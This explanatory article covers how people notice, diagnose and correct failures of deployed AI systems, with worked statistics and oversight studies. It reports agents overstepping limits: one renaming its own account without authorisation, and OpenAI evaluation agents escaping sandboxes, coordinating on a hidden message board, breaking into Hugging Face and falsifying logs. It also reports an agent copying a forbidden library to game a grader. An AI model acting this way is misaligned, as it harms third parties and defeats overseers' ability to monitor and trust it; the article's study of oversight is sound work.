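# Human-in-the-loop troubleshooting of deployed AI systems: how people find and correct model failures

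## What troubleshooting with people involves

Human-in-the-loop troubleshooting is the work people do to find and correct the failures of an AI system already in use. Someone has to encounter the failure, recognize it as one, find its cause, fix it and make sure it stays fixed. Users, developers, reviewers, paid annotators and crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) all do some of this work, as do investigators after a serious incident.

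Engineers have long done the same for ordinary software, but AI systems make the work harder. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why. A conventional program gives the same output for the same input, and when it breaks, it often reports an error where the fault occurred. A system built on a large language model may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next, even though nobody has changed anything. It can also fail silently, so that an early bad decision shows up only as a wrong result at the end, many steps later.

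### The systems and their records

A *deployed system* is one that people rely on for its actual purpose, so its mistakes affect people. Huo and colleagues give the example of a bank that leaves loan approvals to an AI system.

Many such systems consist of *components*, parts that each have a defined input and output. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) worked with a three-component system that writes captions for photographs. A Visual Detector lists words for what it finds in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A Language Model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into likely sentences and passes on the best 500. A Caption Reranker compares these sentences with the image and picks one. Their entire method depends on people being able to inspect what goes into each component and what comes out.

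An *agent* is an AI system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, calls its tools and decides when a run ends. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on office work in a harness named OpenHands. At each step, OpenHands gives the model the history so far and the latest observation, and the model returns its next action, which may be a shell command, Python code or a click in a web browser. The harness then executes the action, adds the result to the history and repeats the process.

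A *trace*, which some papers call a trajectory, records an agent's observations, reasoning text, actions and results in order during one run. Huo and colleagues argue for using traces to debug agents because any agent can produce one, even if its maker keeps the model closed, and because many failures show up nowhere else. Traces are laborious to read, though, because a long task can fill more than 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, most of which are unrelated to any given failure.

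### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people must be able to trust, distinguishes between *fault*, *error* and *failure*, which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gathers the field's main definitions. A fault is the candidate cause of an error. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its makers or users meant it to do.

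An error does not always lead to a failure. An agent may send a malformed command to a tool, get an error message back, and then send a correct one. Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If an object detector in a captioning system reports an object that isn't in the photograph, the detector has failed, but for the whole system the false report is a fault that may or may not make the caption wrong.

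A system can fail even while following its instructions. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count it as a failure when a system departs from its specification, and also when it follows a specification that did not properly describe the system's purpose. A person who has to recognise failures therefore needs to know that purpose as well as the written rules.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply this vocabulary to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They write a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the required outcome, I is the conditions the run must not break, A is the actions the agent is authorized to take, and B is its budget of time and other resources. A run completes the task if G holds at the end. It completes the task within policy only if every action is also in A and the conditions in I hold. A run can also end acceptably without completing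 the task if the agent stops or hands over to a person in a way the specification permits.

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's stored note can be false even when an ordinary integrity check shows that nothing has damaged or altered it, because the note's truth depends on its meaning and its source.

### A renamed account

One trace shows all of this. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 175 tasks around an imaginary software company, with working office websites and coworkers played by a language model. Wang and colleagues used one of the released traces, a run of Amazon's Nova Pro model, as the running example for their study of 95 other failed runs. The agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then clone it (make a local copy) and start a server from it.

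The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page in its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the company directory listed two people with that name. The agent guessed one address each for the repository and the company wiki and ran two web searches, all without success. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". From then on it answered every prompt to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner, 81 times in all, until the run ended after 22 minutes. By then it had not cloned the repository or changed its account name back.

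Wang and colleagues identify the fault as the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. Two errors followed. The directory contained a false identity, and after the agent messaged Mike Chen, its context contained the false statement that it had asked Alex Turner. The failure was that the run ended with no repository and no server. But the rename would have spoiled the run even if the server had started, because the task did not authorize the agent to edit the user directory. The chat software allowed the edit because administrators may make it, so only someone who knew the purpose of the task could have identified it as wrong.

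The word "candidate" in the definition of a fault matters here because this sequence of events doesn't prove that the rename made the agent write to Mike Chen. The agent might have picked the wrong colleague anyway. To find out, someone would have to rerun the task with only that decision changed. Wang and colleagues account for this uncertainty by marking each link in such a chain as observed, supported by an intervention, or merely hypothesised.

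The traces contained plenty of evidence for a reader to find. The directory listing displayed the same name twice. The message window's header showed Mike Chen's name above a greeting to Alex. Anyone who opened the log would find 81 near-identical replies in a row hard to miss. But even experts need to take care to read a trace correctly. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut as an agent renaming another user, whereas Wang and colleagues, who give the sequence action by action, found that the agent had renamed itself.

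This was a test run in a sandbox company that its makers can reset. Both colleagues were fictional, and no customer was waiting for the server. The model is now old, and one run isn't enough to tell how often agents do such things.

### Five steps and who takes them

Troubleshooting breaks down into five steps, and the renamed account gives each of them something concrete to do.

| Step | Who usually takes it | What it would mean for the renamed account |
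|---|---|---|
| Notice: come across the failure or a sign of it | Users, reviewers | See that the agent keeps repeating that it is waiting |
| Recognise: judge that something is wrong | Users, reviewers, crowd workers, annotators | See that Mike Chen is not Alex Turner, and that editing the directory was no part of the task |
| Locate the cause | Developers, annotators, investigators | Follow the trace back to the decision to rename the account |
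| Correct | Developers; users and reviewers while a run is going on; crowd workers on single outputs | Restore the account's name, write to the real Alex Turner, bar the agent from editing the directory |
| Check the correction | Developers, reviewers, users | Run the task again, along with tasks that worked before |

A failure can easily reach a person without the person recognising it, so the first two steps are separate. For example, a user may see a wrong answer on the screen and think it is right.

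Users mostly supply symptoms. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* — 

a paper from 2026 that sets real users of agents beside simulated ones — includes a session in which a real user complains "yea dude its just like not updating" and describes what is on the screen. In a replay of the session, a language model playing the user names the programming mistake, the file it is in and the repair. That simulator put code into its turns 3.46 times as often as real users did. Real users, in other words, leave much more of the diagnosis to somebody else.

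Nushi and colleagues divided the work differently. Crowd workers scored the captions and corrected the output of single components, such as the detector's list of words. The system's designers decided which corrections were worth trying and used the results to choose what to improve. The workers needed no knowledge of machine learning because they only had to look at a picture and a list.

Annotators follow written instructions to label what went wrong in recorded outputs or traces, often long after the event. Reviewers have the authority to decide whether an output goes out or an action goes ahead. Investigators come in from outside the daily work, usually because a failure had consequences, and reconstruct what happened from the available records.

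Correction includes both rescuing the run that is going wrong and changing the system so that it does not repeat the mistake, two jobs that Huo and colleagues separate. A user who tells the agent "that's Mike, not Alex" has done only the first. The last step, checking, has to cover both the original failure and possible *regressions*, things that worked before the correction and fail after it.

### Before an action, during a run, after it

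The moment at which a person steps in limits what the person can still change.

In review before an action, the agent pauses and a person allows or refuses what it is about to do, for instance through a permission prompt, which is a request to approve a single action. Refusing the action prevents its effects. In the case of the renamed account, the agent would have asked for approval to edit the user directory near the start of the run, before it had written to anyone.

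Review during a run means that a person follows the work and can interrupt it, or that the harness alerts a person when something triggers a rule. Wang and colleagues suggest a rule for this case that escalates after a fixed number of identical waiting turns. With a limit of five, a person would have learned of the problem 76 turns sooner, though the account would already have been renamed.

A reviewer who examines a run after it ends has the complete trace and no time pressure, but by then the agent's actions have already affected other systems. If the developers restored the agent's memory to an earlier point, the chat system would still list two Alex Turners, and someone would have to change the name back.

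### Labelling and testing

Labelling training data is human work that resembles troubleshooting. The three components of the captioning system learned from MSCOCO, a collection of 160,000 images, each with five captions written by people. Those people supplied right answers in advance, without seeing any of the system's output. Nushi and colleagues' crowd workers, by contrast, judged and corrected what the finished system had produced for 1,000 images.

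Troubleshooting also differs from testing before release, in which people choose inputs and look for failures. Troubleshooters start from a failure and work back to its cause. A tester has to decide beforehand what counts as correct behaviour, which Huo and colleagues call the oracle problem. This is severe for agents, because many different answers can be acceptable, and an answer that suits a technical lead may not suit a product manager. A troubleshooter has a concrete case to examine but may be unable to reproduce it, because the agent can act differently when given the same input.

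Troubleshooting in live use overlaps with testing. Developers can turn a failure from live use into a test for the next version, and researchers often study troubleshooting on test material. The renamed account comes from a benchmark, and Nushi and colleagues' 1,000 images came from a research collection, although the captioning system was in real-world use. Researchers can use such material to measure how well people judge or correct a failure they are shown, but not how many failures people notice in live use.

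### The usual case for a human in the loop

Organisations rely heavily on people when they deploy agents. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The reasoning for this is rarely written out in full. It rests on five premises. The second, third and fourth each depend on the one before, since a person can only recognise a failure that has reached them, and can only trace the cause of a failure they have recognised.

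1. **Failures reach a person.** Someone sees the wrong output, the odd action or its consequences, either because they were looking or because a complaint or an alarm brought it to them.
2. **The person recognises them.** Faced with a failure, the person judges it to be one, and does not reject so much correct work that the judgement becomes useless.
3. **The person can find the cause.** From the failure, and from whatever records the system keeps, somebody can work back to the component, step or decision that needs to change.
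4. **The correction works and lasts.** The change removes the failure, does not break something else, and still holds when the system meets new inputs or its makers replace the model.
5. **All this keeps up as systems become faster and better.** Faster systems produce more actions than before for each hour of human attention. Better ones fail less often, so that a reviewer sees more correct work between one failure and the next, and the failures that remain may be harder to see.

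## How failures come to a person's attention

The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop assumes that failures reach a person. *Coverage* is the share of a system's failures that reach at least one person. It is hard to measure because the total includes failures nobody has seen. For example, an organisation with ten complaints on file knows very little about how often its system fails.

People learn of failures in four main ways: users complain, reviewers read a random sample of cases, someone organises a search for mistakes, or an automatic monitor flags suspicious cases for a person to review.

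### User reports

People who complain know what they wanted from the system, while a reviewer often has to guess. But a developer can't tell from a single complaint how often the system fails this way.

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, tried to find patterns across failure reports, which are end users' descriptions of how or why a model went wrong. They built a tool, Deblinder, that lets developers group similar reports and check whether a suspected pattern holds, and they tested it with ten AI practitioners. The model improved when they collected more data from the groups of cases that developers had picked out.

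All of this depends on a user noticing that something went wrong. A failure is silent when what the user sees looks just like success. If a bank leaves loan approvals to an AI system, wrongly refused applicants get the same letter as rightly refused ones, and wrongly approved applicants have no reason to complain. The renamed account would also have been a silent failure if the agent had gone on to start the server, because the person who asked for the server would have been satisfied.

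Sometimes the people harmed aren't users at all and don't know that an AI system was involved.

### Random samples

A reviewer can find failures without waiting for complaints by reading a random sample of cases, though this takes a lot of reading. Failures that nobody reports are as likely to appear in the sample as those that prompt complaints.

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its cases. The chance that one case is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases are all fine is (1 − p)^n. The reviewer therefore meets at least one failure with probability

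1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs with probability p, a reviewer needs to read n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) randomly chosen cases, which is close to 3/p when failures are rare. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 cases, that is 2,995 cases. If the reviewer recognises only half of the failures they read, p becomes p/2 and the number of cases roughly doubles.

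| How often the system fails | Cases for a 95% chance of catching one, if the reviewer recognises every failure | The same, if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Reviewing 2,995 cases would take about 50 hours at one minute per case, or about 500 hours at ten minutes per case, which would be fast for a long agent trace.

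Even then, the reviewer has only a good chance of seeing at least one failure. If the system has handled a million cases and failed in 1,000 of them, someone who reads 2,995 cases will see three of the failures on average, or 0.3% of them. That may be enough for the developers, who now know that this kind of failure exists and can look for its cause, but it doesn't help the other 997 or so people whose cases went wrong.

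Finding no failures in a sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. A reviewer who finds none in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. If they recognise only half of the failures they see, that limit rises to about 1 in 50. The cases must also be drawn from everything the system did in the period, because one afternoon's output only shows how the system performed that afternoon.

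The reviewer sees only what the record contains. If the system refused a loan, for example, the reviewer can see the refusal in the file but can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid.

To save effort, people can review only the cases where a model reports low confidence. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, point out that this shows users where the model is unsure but is likely to miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Random samples are also likely to miss them because such mistakes are rare.

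### Searches for unknown unknowns

An *unknown unknown* is a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) repeats an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which all the cats have light fur and all the dogs have dark fur. It then labels light-furred dogs as cats with high confidence. Such mistakes tend to be harmful because organisations direct their safeguards at low-confidence predictions.

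Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search for a model's errors into a game, "Beat the Machine". Players submitted the addresses of web pages they thought would fool a hate speech classifier. They could query the model as they played, so they developed theories about where it was weak. The game paid them more when the model was more confidently wrong. After some trial and error, the designers also rewarded variety to discourage players from submitting near-copies of one successful page. Attenberg and colleagues found that players identified more errors than the standard sampling methods did, and many more of the confident ones. The errors tended to fall into coherent areas that the model had missed altogether.

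Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) gave more of the searching to an algorithm. It starts with cases that the model has already classified but nobody has checked, and groups them by similarity in content and in the model's confidence. It then chooses which group the next case for a person to label should come from. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the algorithm must divide a fixed number of labels between trying unfamiliar groups and returning to the one that has produced the best results so far. Finding an unknown unknown earns a reward of one unit, minus a deduction for the labelling effort, such as the number of words the person had to read. The algorithm tracks the average reward from each group and sends the person more cases from the groups with high averages.

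A player of "Beat the Machine" could think of a kind of page that was new to the classifier, whereas the bandit searches only cases that have already been collected.

Maurer and Bennette objected to how researchers had been scoring these searches. Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Bansal and Weld, counted any error above a confidence threshold, typically 65%, as a discovery. But predictions made with 70% confidence should be wrong 30% of the time, so finding those errors shows only that the model's reported confidence is accurate. Maurer and Bennette also tested Bansal and Weld's measure, which rewards finding errors spread widely over the data, on four datasets. Simply checking the least confident predictions first scored higher on this measure than the search designed for it.

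Their answer was the *standardized discovery ratio*. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, define it as

SDR = (errors found) / (sum of 1 − confidence over all the cases checked)

The ratio divides the number of errors found by the number expected if the model's confidence is accurate. If a person checks 100 predictions, each made with 90% confidence, the expected number is 10. Finding 10 errors gives a ratio of 1, which is no better than drawing at random from predictions of the same confidence. Finding 25 gives 2.5, which suggests that the search has found something the model is systematically bad at. Bennette and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the model is overconfident in general, because the cases were chosen deliberately and proof would require a random sample.

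To raise the ratio, the researchers measured how small an alteration to each image would change the classifier's answer, then compared its size with what was usual for predictions of the same confidence. The person first reviewed the images that needed unusually small alterations. This method found errors at a higher rate than the model's confidence implied, even after the researchers had corrected the classifiers' confidence scores using separate data.

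The design of these experiments favours the search. In the four datasets that Maurer and Bennette used, researchers had built in the blind spot, for instance by leaving black cats out of the training photographs. Stored correct labels also took the place of a human reviewer, so every failure the search returned was recognised, whereas a real reviewer would miss some.

Searches of this kind need a fixed set of labels and a confidence score for every prediction, which an agent that takes a hundred actions doesn't provide. People now mostly use other language models to search agents' records for unnoticed failures. After the July break-in described below, OpenAI searched the reasoning text, actions and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs for behaviour like that in the incident. In one training run, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without access to the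 original. It got hold of the original anyway and copied it, and the automatic grader rewarded the result. The failure was silent because the high score gave nobody a reason to open the trace. OpenAI also found that cheating of this sort had increased over the training runs that led to the model. The evidence was already in the records, but OpenAI's researchers only searched for it once they knew what to look for.

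### Automatic monitors

A monitor checks cases as they happen and alerts a person when something matches a rule or looks unusual. The rule Wang and colleagues suggest for repeated waiting turns is simple. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, uses a more elaborate system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using a language model to sort security signals so that staff see the few that matter rather than the daily noise.

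A monitor can check every case, which no group of reviewers could do, but people see only the cases it flags. Suppose a system performs 100,000 actions a day and 100 of them are failures. A monitor that flags 80% of the failures and 1% of everything else sends people about 1,080 cases a day. Only 80 of these are real failures, so more than nine in ten alerts are false, and somebody has to read them all. Raising the threshold for an alert gives people fewer cases to read, but the monitor also catches fewer failures.

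Monitors also miss failures in places where nobody has installed one. OpenAI had long used models to read its agents' reasoning text, but mainly for internal coding work. It did this much less for research runs, where the break-in began.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in isolated environments without some of the safeguards its products have. The agents escaped, coordinated through an improvised message board in an internal store of software packages, and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The failure happened in testing rather than in a deployed product, but the systems they broke into were in daily use.

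OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows who saw what. Agents had first posted on a message board of this kind on 12 May.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know of the board in early July |
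| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation run that was using the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring picked up the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents, and on 16 July published an account without knowing whose they were |
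| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly, but accounts of the exact date differ. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Since the agents lost access on 13 July, that would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the intrusion began. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Among other repairs, it later made sure that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

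OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and 69 days after the first message. On 17 July its staff had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which by OpenAI's account played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Each company had part of the evidence. Responders made the connection when they found the credentials and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

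Failures reached people at OpenAI three times before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the early warnings in its headline. The team that saw the message board in May could not have shut it down, and the on-call staff who could have stopped the run in June judged that they didn't need to. OpenAI still did well on coverage, which counts a failure as seen once any person has seen it.

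OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident. A page is also only useful if the person who gets it acts, and OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitors need protection too. Axios reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

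Two other cases from the same summer provide less evidence about internal detection. OpenAI learned in August of agent access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, at least a month earlier. In July, during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which contributions to accept, rejected malicious code through ordinary review before it could take effect.

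### How outside investigators read the record

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to its offices, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work there. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

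Coverage was again the first problem, because the investigators initially received only some of the relevant records. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. That search could only find agents whose behavior matched one of those signs. On a later visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for agents that had interacted with the message board, and they revised their findings considerably. The two sets together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts, and the investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

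To find out what was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 is big enough for an estimate like that but too small to rule out a rare kind of message, since one that made up 1% of the total would be absent from such a sample 37% of the time.

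Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. So they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and spot-checked the results. The reading agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the reading agent's summary never made clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had misled them on purpose, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also think the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the model. Hugging Face similarly relied on a language model to go through more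 than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

The record was not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified how the log showed some of their actions in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. However, their automated search had missed some that they found by other means, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

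People who have read the evidence still disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as looking for the test's solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests' challenges and solutions, which fits OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own figures partly support this view. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many of those 198 tasks may be impossible, in which case there would be no solutions for the agents to steal.

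OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, but they state that they disclose any removal important to their conclusions. A commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. The agreed period excluded the May sighting, and the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's handling of the alerts, so the dates of its early warnings rest on the company's own account.

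## Which errors people recognise and which they miss

The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop depends on that person recognising the failures that reach them. People become less attentive over a long session of approvals, but they also miss errors when they are fresh, have the whole record in front of them and are looking for mistakes.

### Measuring recognition

A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs they reject, and their *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs they reject. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%.

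Two reviewers can have the same accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, but make different errors. Suppose a strict reviewer rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 50% of right ones, and a lenient reviewer rejects 50% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. When half of the outputs are wrong, both are 70% accurate. A University of Birmingham handout gives the formula for this case as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs rejected) and F is the false alarm rate (the share of right outputs rejected). If only 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the strict reviewer catches 45 of them and blocks 475 good outputs, while the lenient one catches 25 and blocks 95.

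Psychologists separate the two things that go into such scores with signal detection theory, which they first applied to faint sounds and lights. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes accuracy as a mixture of how well someone can tell two cases apart and how cautiously they respond. The theory supposes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer rejects an output when the suspicion passes a threshold, the *response criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. The formulas are

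d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The criterion c is measured from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. The reviewer leans towards accepting when c is positive and towards rejecting when it is negative. In an example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a hit rate of 93.32% and a false alarm rate of 30.85% give d′ = 2.0 and c = −0.5.

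The strict and the lenient reviewer both have a d′ of 1.28, but their criteria are −0.64 and +0.64 respectively. They are equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones and differ only in how much suspicion they need before they reject an output.

Telling reviewers to be stricter may only make them readier to report errors (a shift in criterion), so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Improving reviewers' ability to tell errors from correct outputs (d′) requires other changes, such as better evidence or more knowledge. Radiologists were found to disagree about the same X-rays partly because some were readier than others to report disease. They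 were then instructed to go through all the images with a liberal criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI and include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Unfair outputs are hard to spot when a reviewer judges one case at a time, because a single refused loan may look ordinary until someone compares it with many others.

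The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of output. Accept-or-reject answers alone can't show whether that is true.

### A guessed ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Magentic-UI shows its user a plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

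In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked whether the person and agent together had reached the goal. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the pair failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 to answer a question about the Seattle Aquarium.

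The aquarium question was how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets if they went four times in a year. With four visits, any mistake in a ticket price is multiplied by four. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and gave an ordinary sum of money as its answer. Three of the six participants noticed that the price was a guess, but none of those three got to the right answer afterwards.

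A second difficulty, which the researchers did not count as an error, was that the aquarium charges different prices on different days. Three participants noticed this. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices.

These figures show how often the pair failed, not how often the person recognised an error, since a person can recognise an error without managing to correct it. The figure for the guessed price, three out of six, comes closest to a recognition rate. A person can also recognise a problem and choose not to act on it. One participant saw that the agent was taking its aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

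Participants complained most about the length of the record. They found the text and screenshots repetitive and had trouble following a run again after doing something else, so the obvious remedy is a summary.

### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries and asked 12 people to judge answers from finished runs. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. Participants could mark an answer as correct, incorrect, or lacking enough information to confirm. They always had access to the full trace too.

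The flowchart display drew the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display gave a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The third display, called a specification, listed requirements and assumptions instead of the agent's path. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the task is to find a train fare for a Friday, the search must cover Friday trains. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer, such as supposing that a family buying a museum membership won't bring guests.

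The researchers made all the displays by hand and followed the trace where it differed from reality. So if the agent claimed to have met a requirement when it had not, the list showed a tick beside that requirement.

Each display came with one right answer and two wrong ones. The table shows the results as counts derived from the published percentages, along with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers misjudged | d′ | c |
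|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 1.8, after adjustment | 0.5, after adjustment |

For the flowchart, z(H) = z(0.391) = −0.28 and z(F) = z(0.083) = −1.38, so d′ = −0.28 + 1.38 = 1.1 and c = −(−0.28 − 1.38)/2 = 0.8. For the citations, z(0.522) = 0.05 and z(0.167) = −0.97, so d′ = 1.0 and c = 0.5. On these numbers, people with the citation display rejected more wrong answers than people with the flowchart because they were more willing to reject answers in general, and they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

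That result illustrates what the measures do, but it should not be believed, because the flowchart's false alarm rate rests on one answer from one person. If one more participant had misjudged the right answer, the flowchart's d′ would have been 0.7 instead of 1.1. The list of requirements has no false alarms, and z(0) is minus infinity, so its d′ would be infinite without an adjustment. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, gives a conventional adjustment, which replaces a rate of zero with 1/N. With 12 answers, this amounts to assuming one false alarm, and the d′ of 1.8 depends on that assumption.

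Each display also had its own tasks. People may have done worse with the flowchart because an answer about family hikes in Yellowstone is harder to check than one about gyms near a park in New York. The third possible reply, "insufficient information", makes both rates harder to interpret. The lead researcher decided before the analysis on which tasks that reply would count as correct. It counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. It also counted as correct for the one right answer shown with the flowchart. Someone who couldn't tell whether an answer was right could therefore get credit for recognising an error with one display and lose a point with another.

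Participants also spent longer on wrong answers when they had the list of requirements, an average of 542 seconds compared with 427 with the flowchart and 294 with the citations. They went back to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some of the higher hit rate with the list may come from this extra reading.

People ranked the full trace last of the four options for general preference, but the eight who also ranked the options by how well they supported checking put it first.

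### Faster and more confident

The third study was better balanced. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant place in the trace and the screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per answer. They replied yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

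With the new interface, participants spent an average of 230 seconds on the errors they found, down from 271. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers out of 48.

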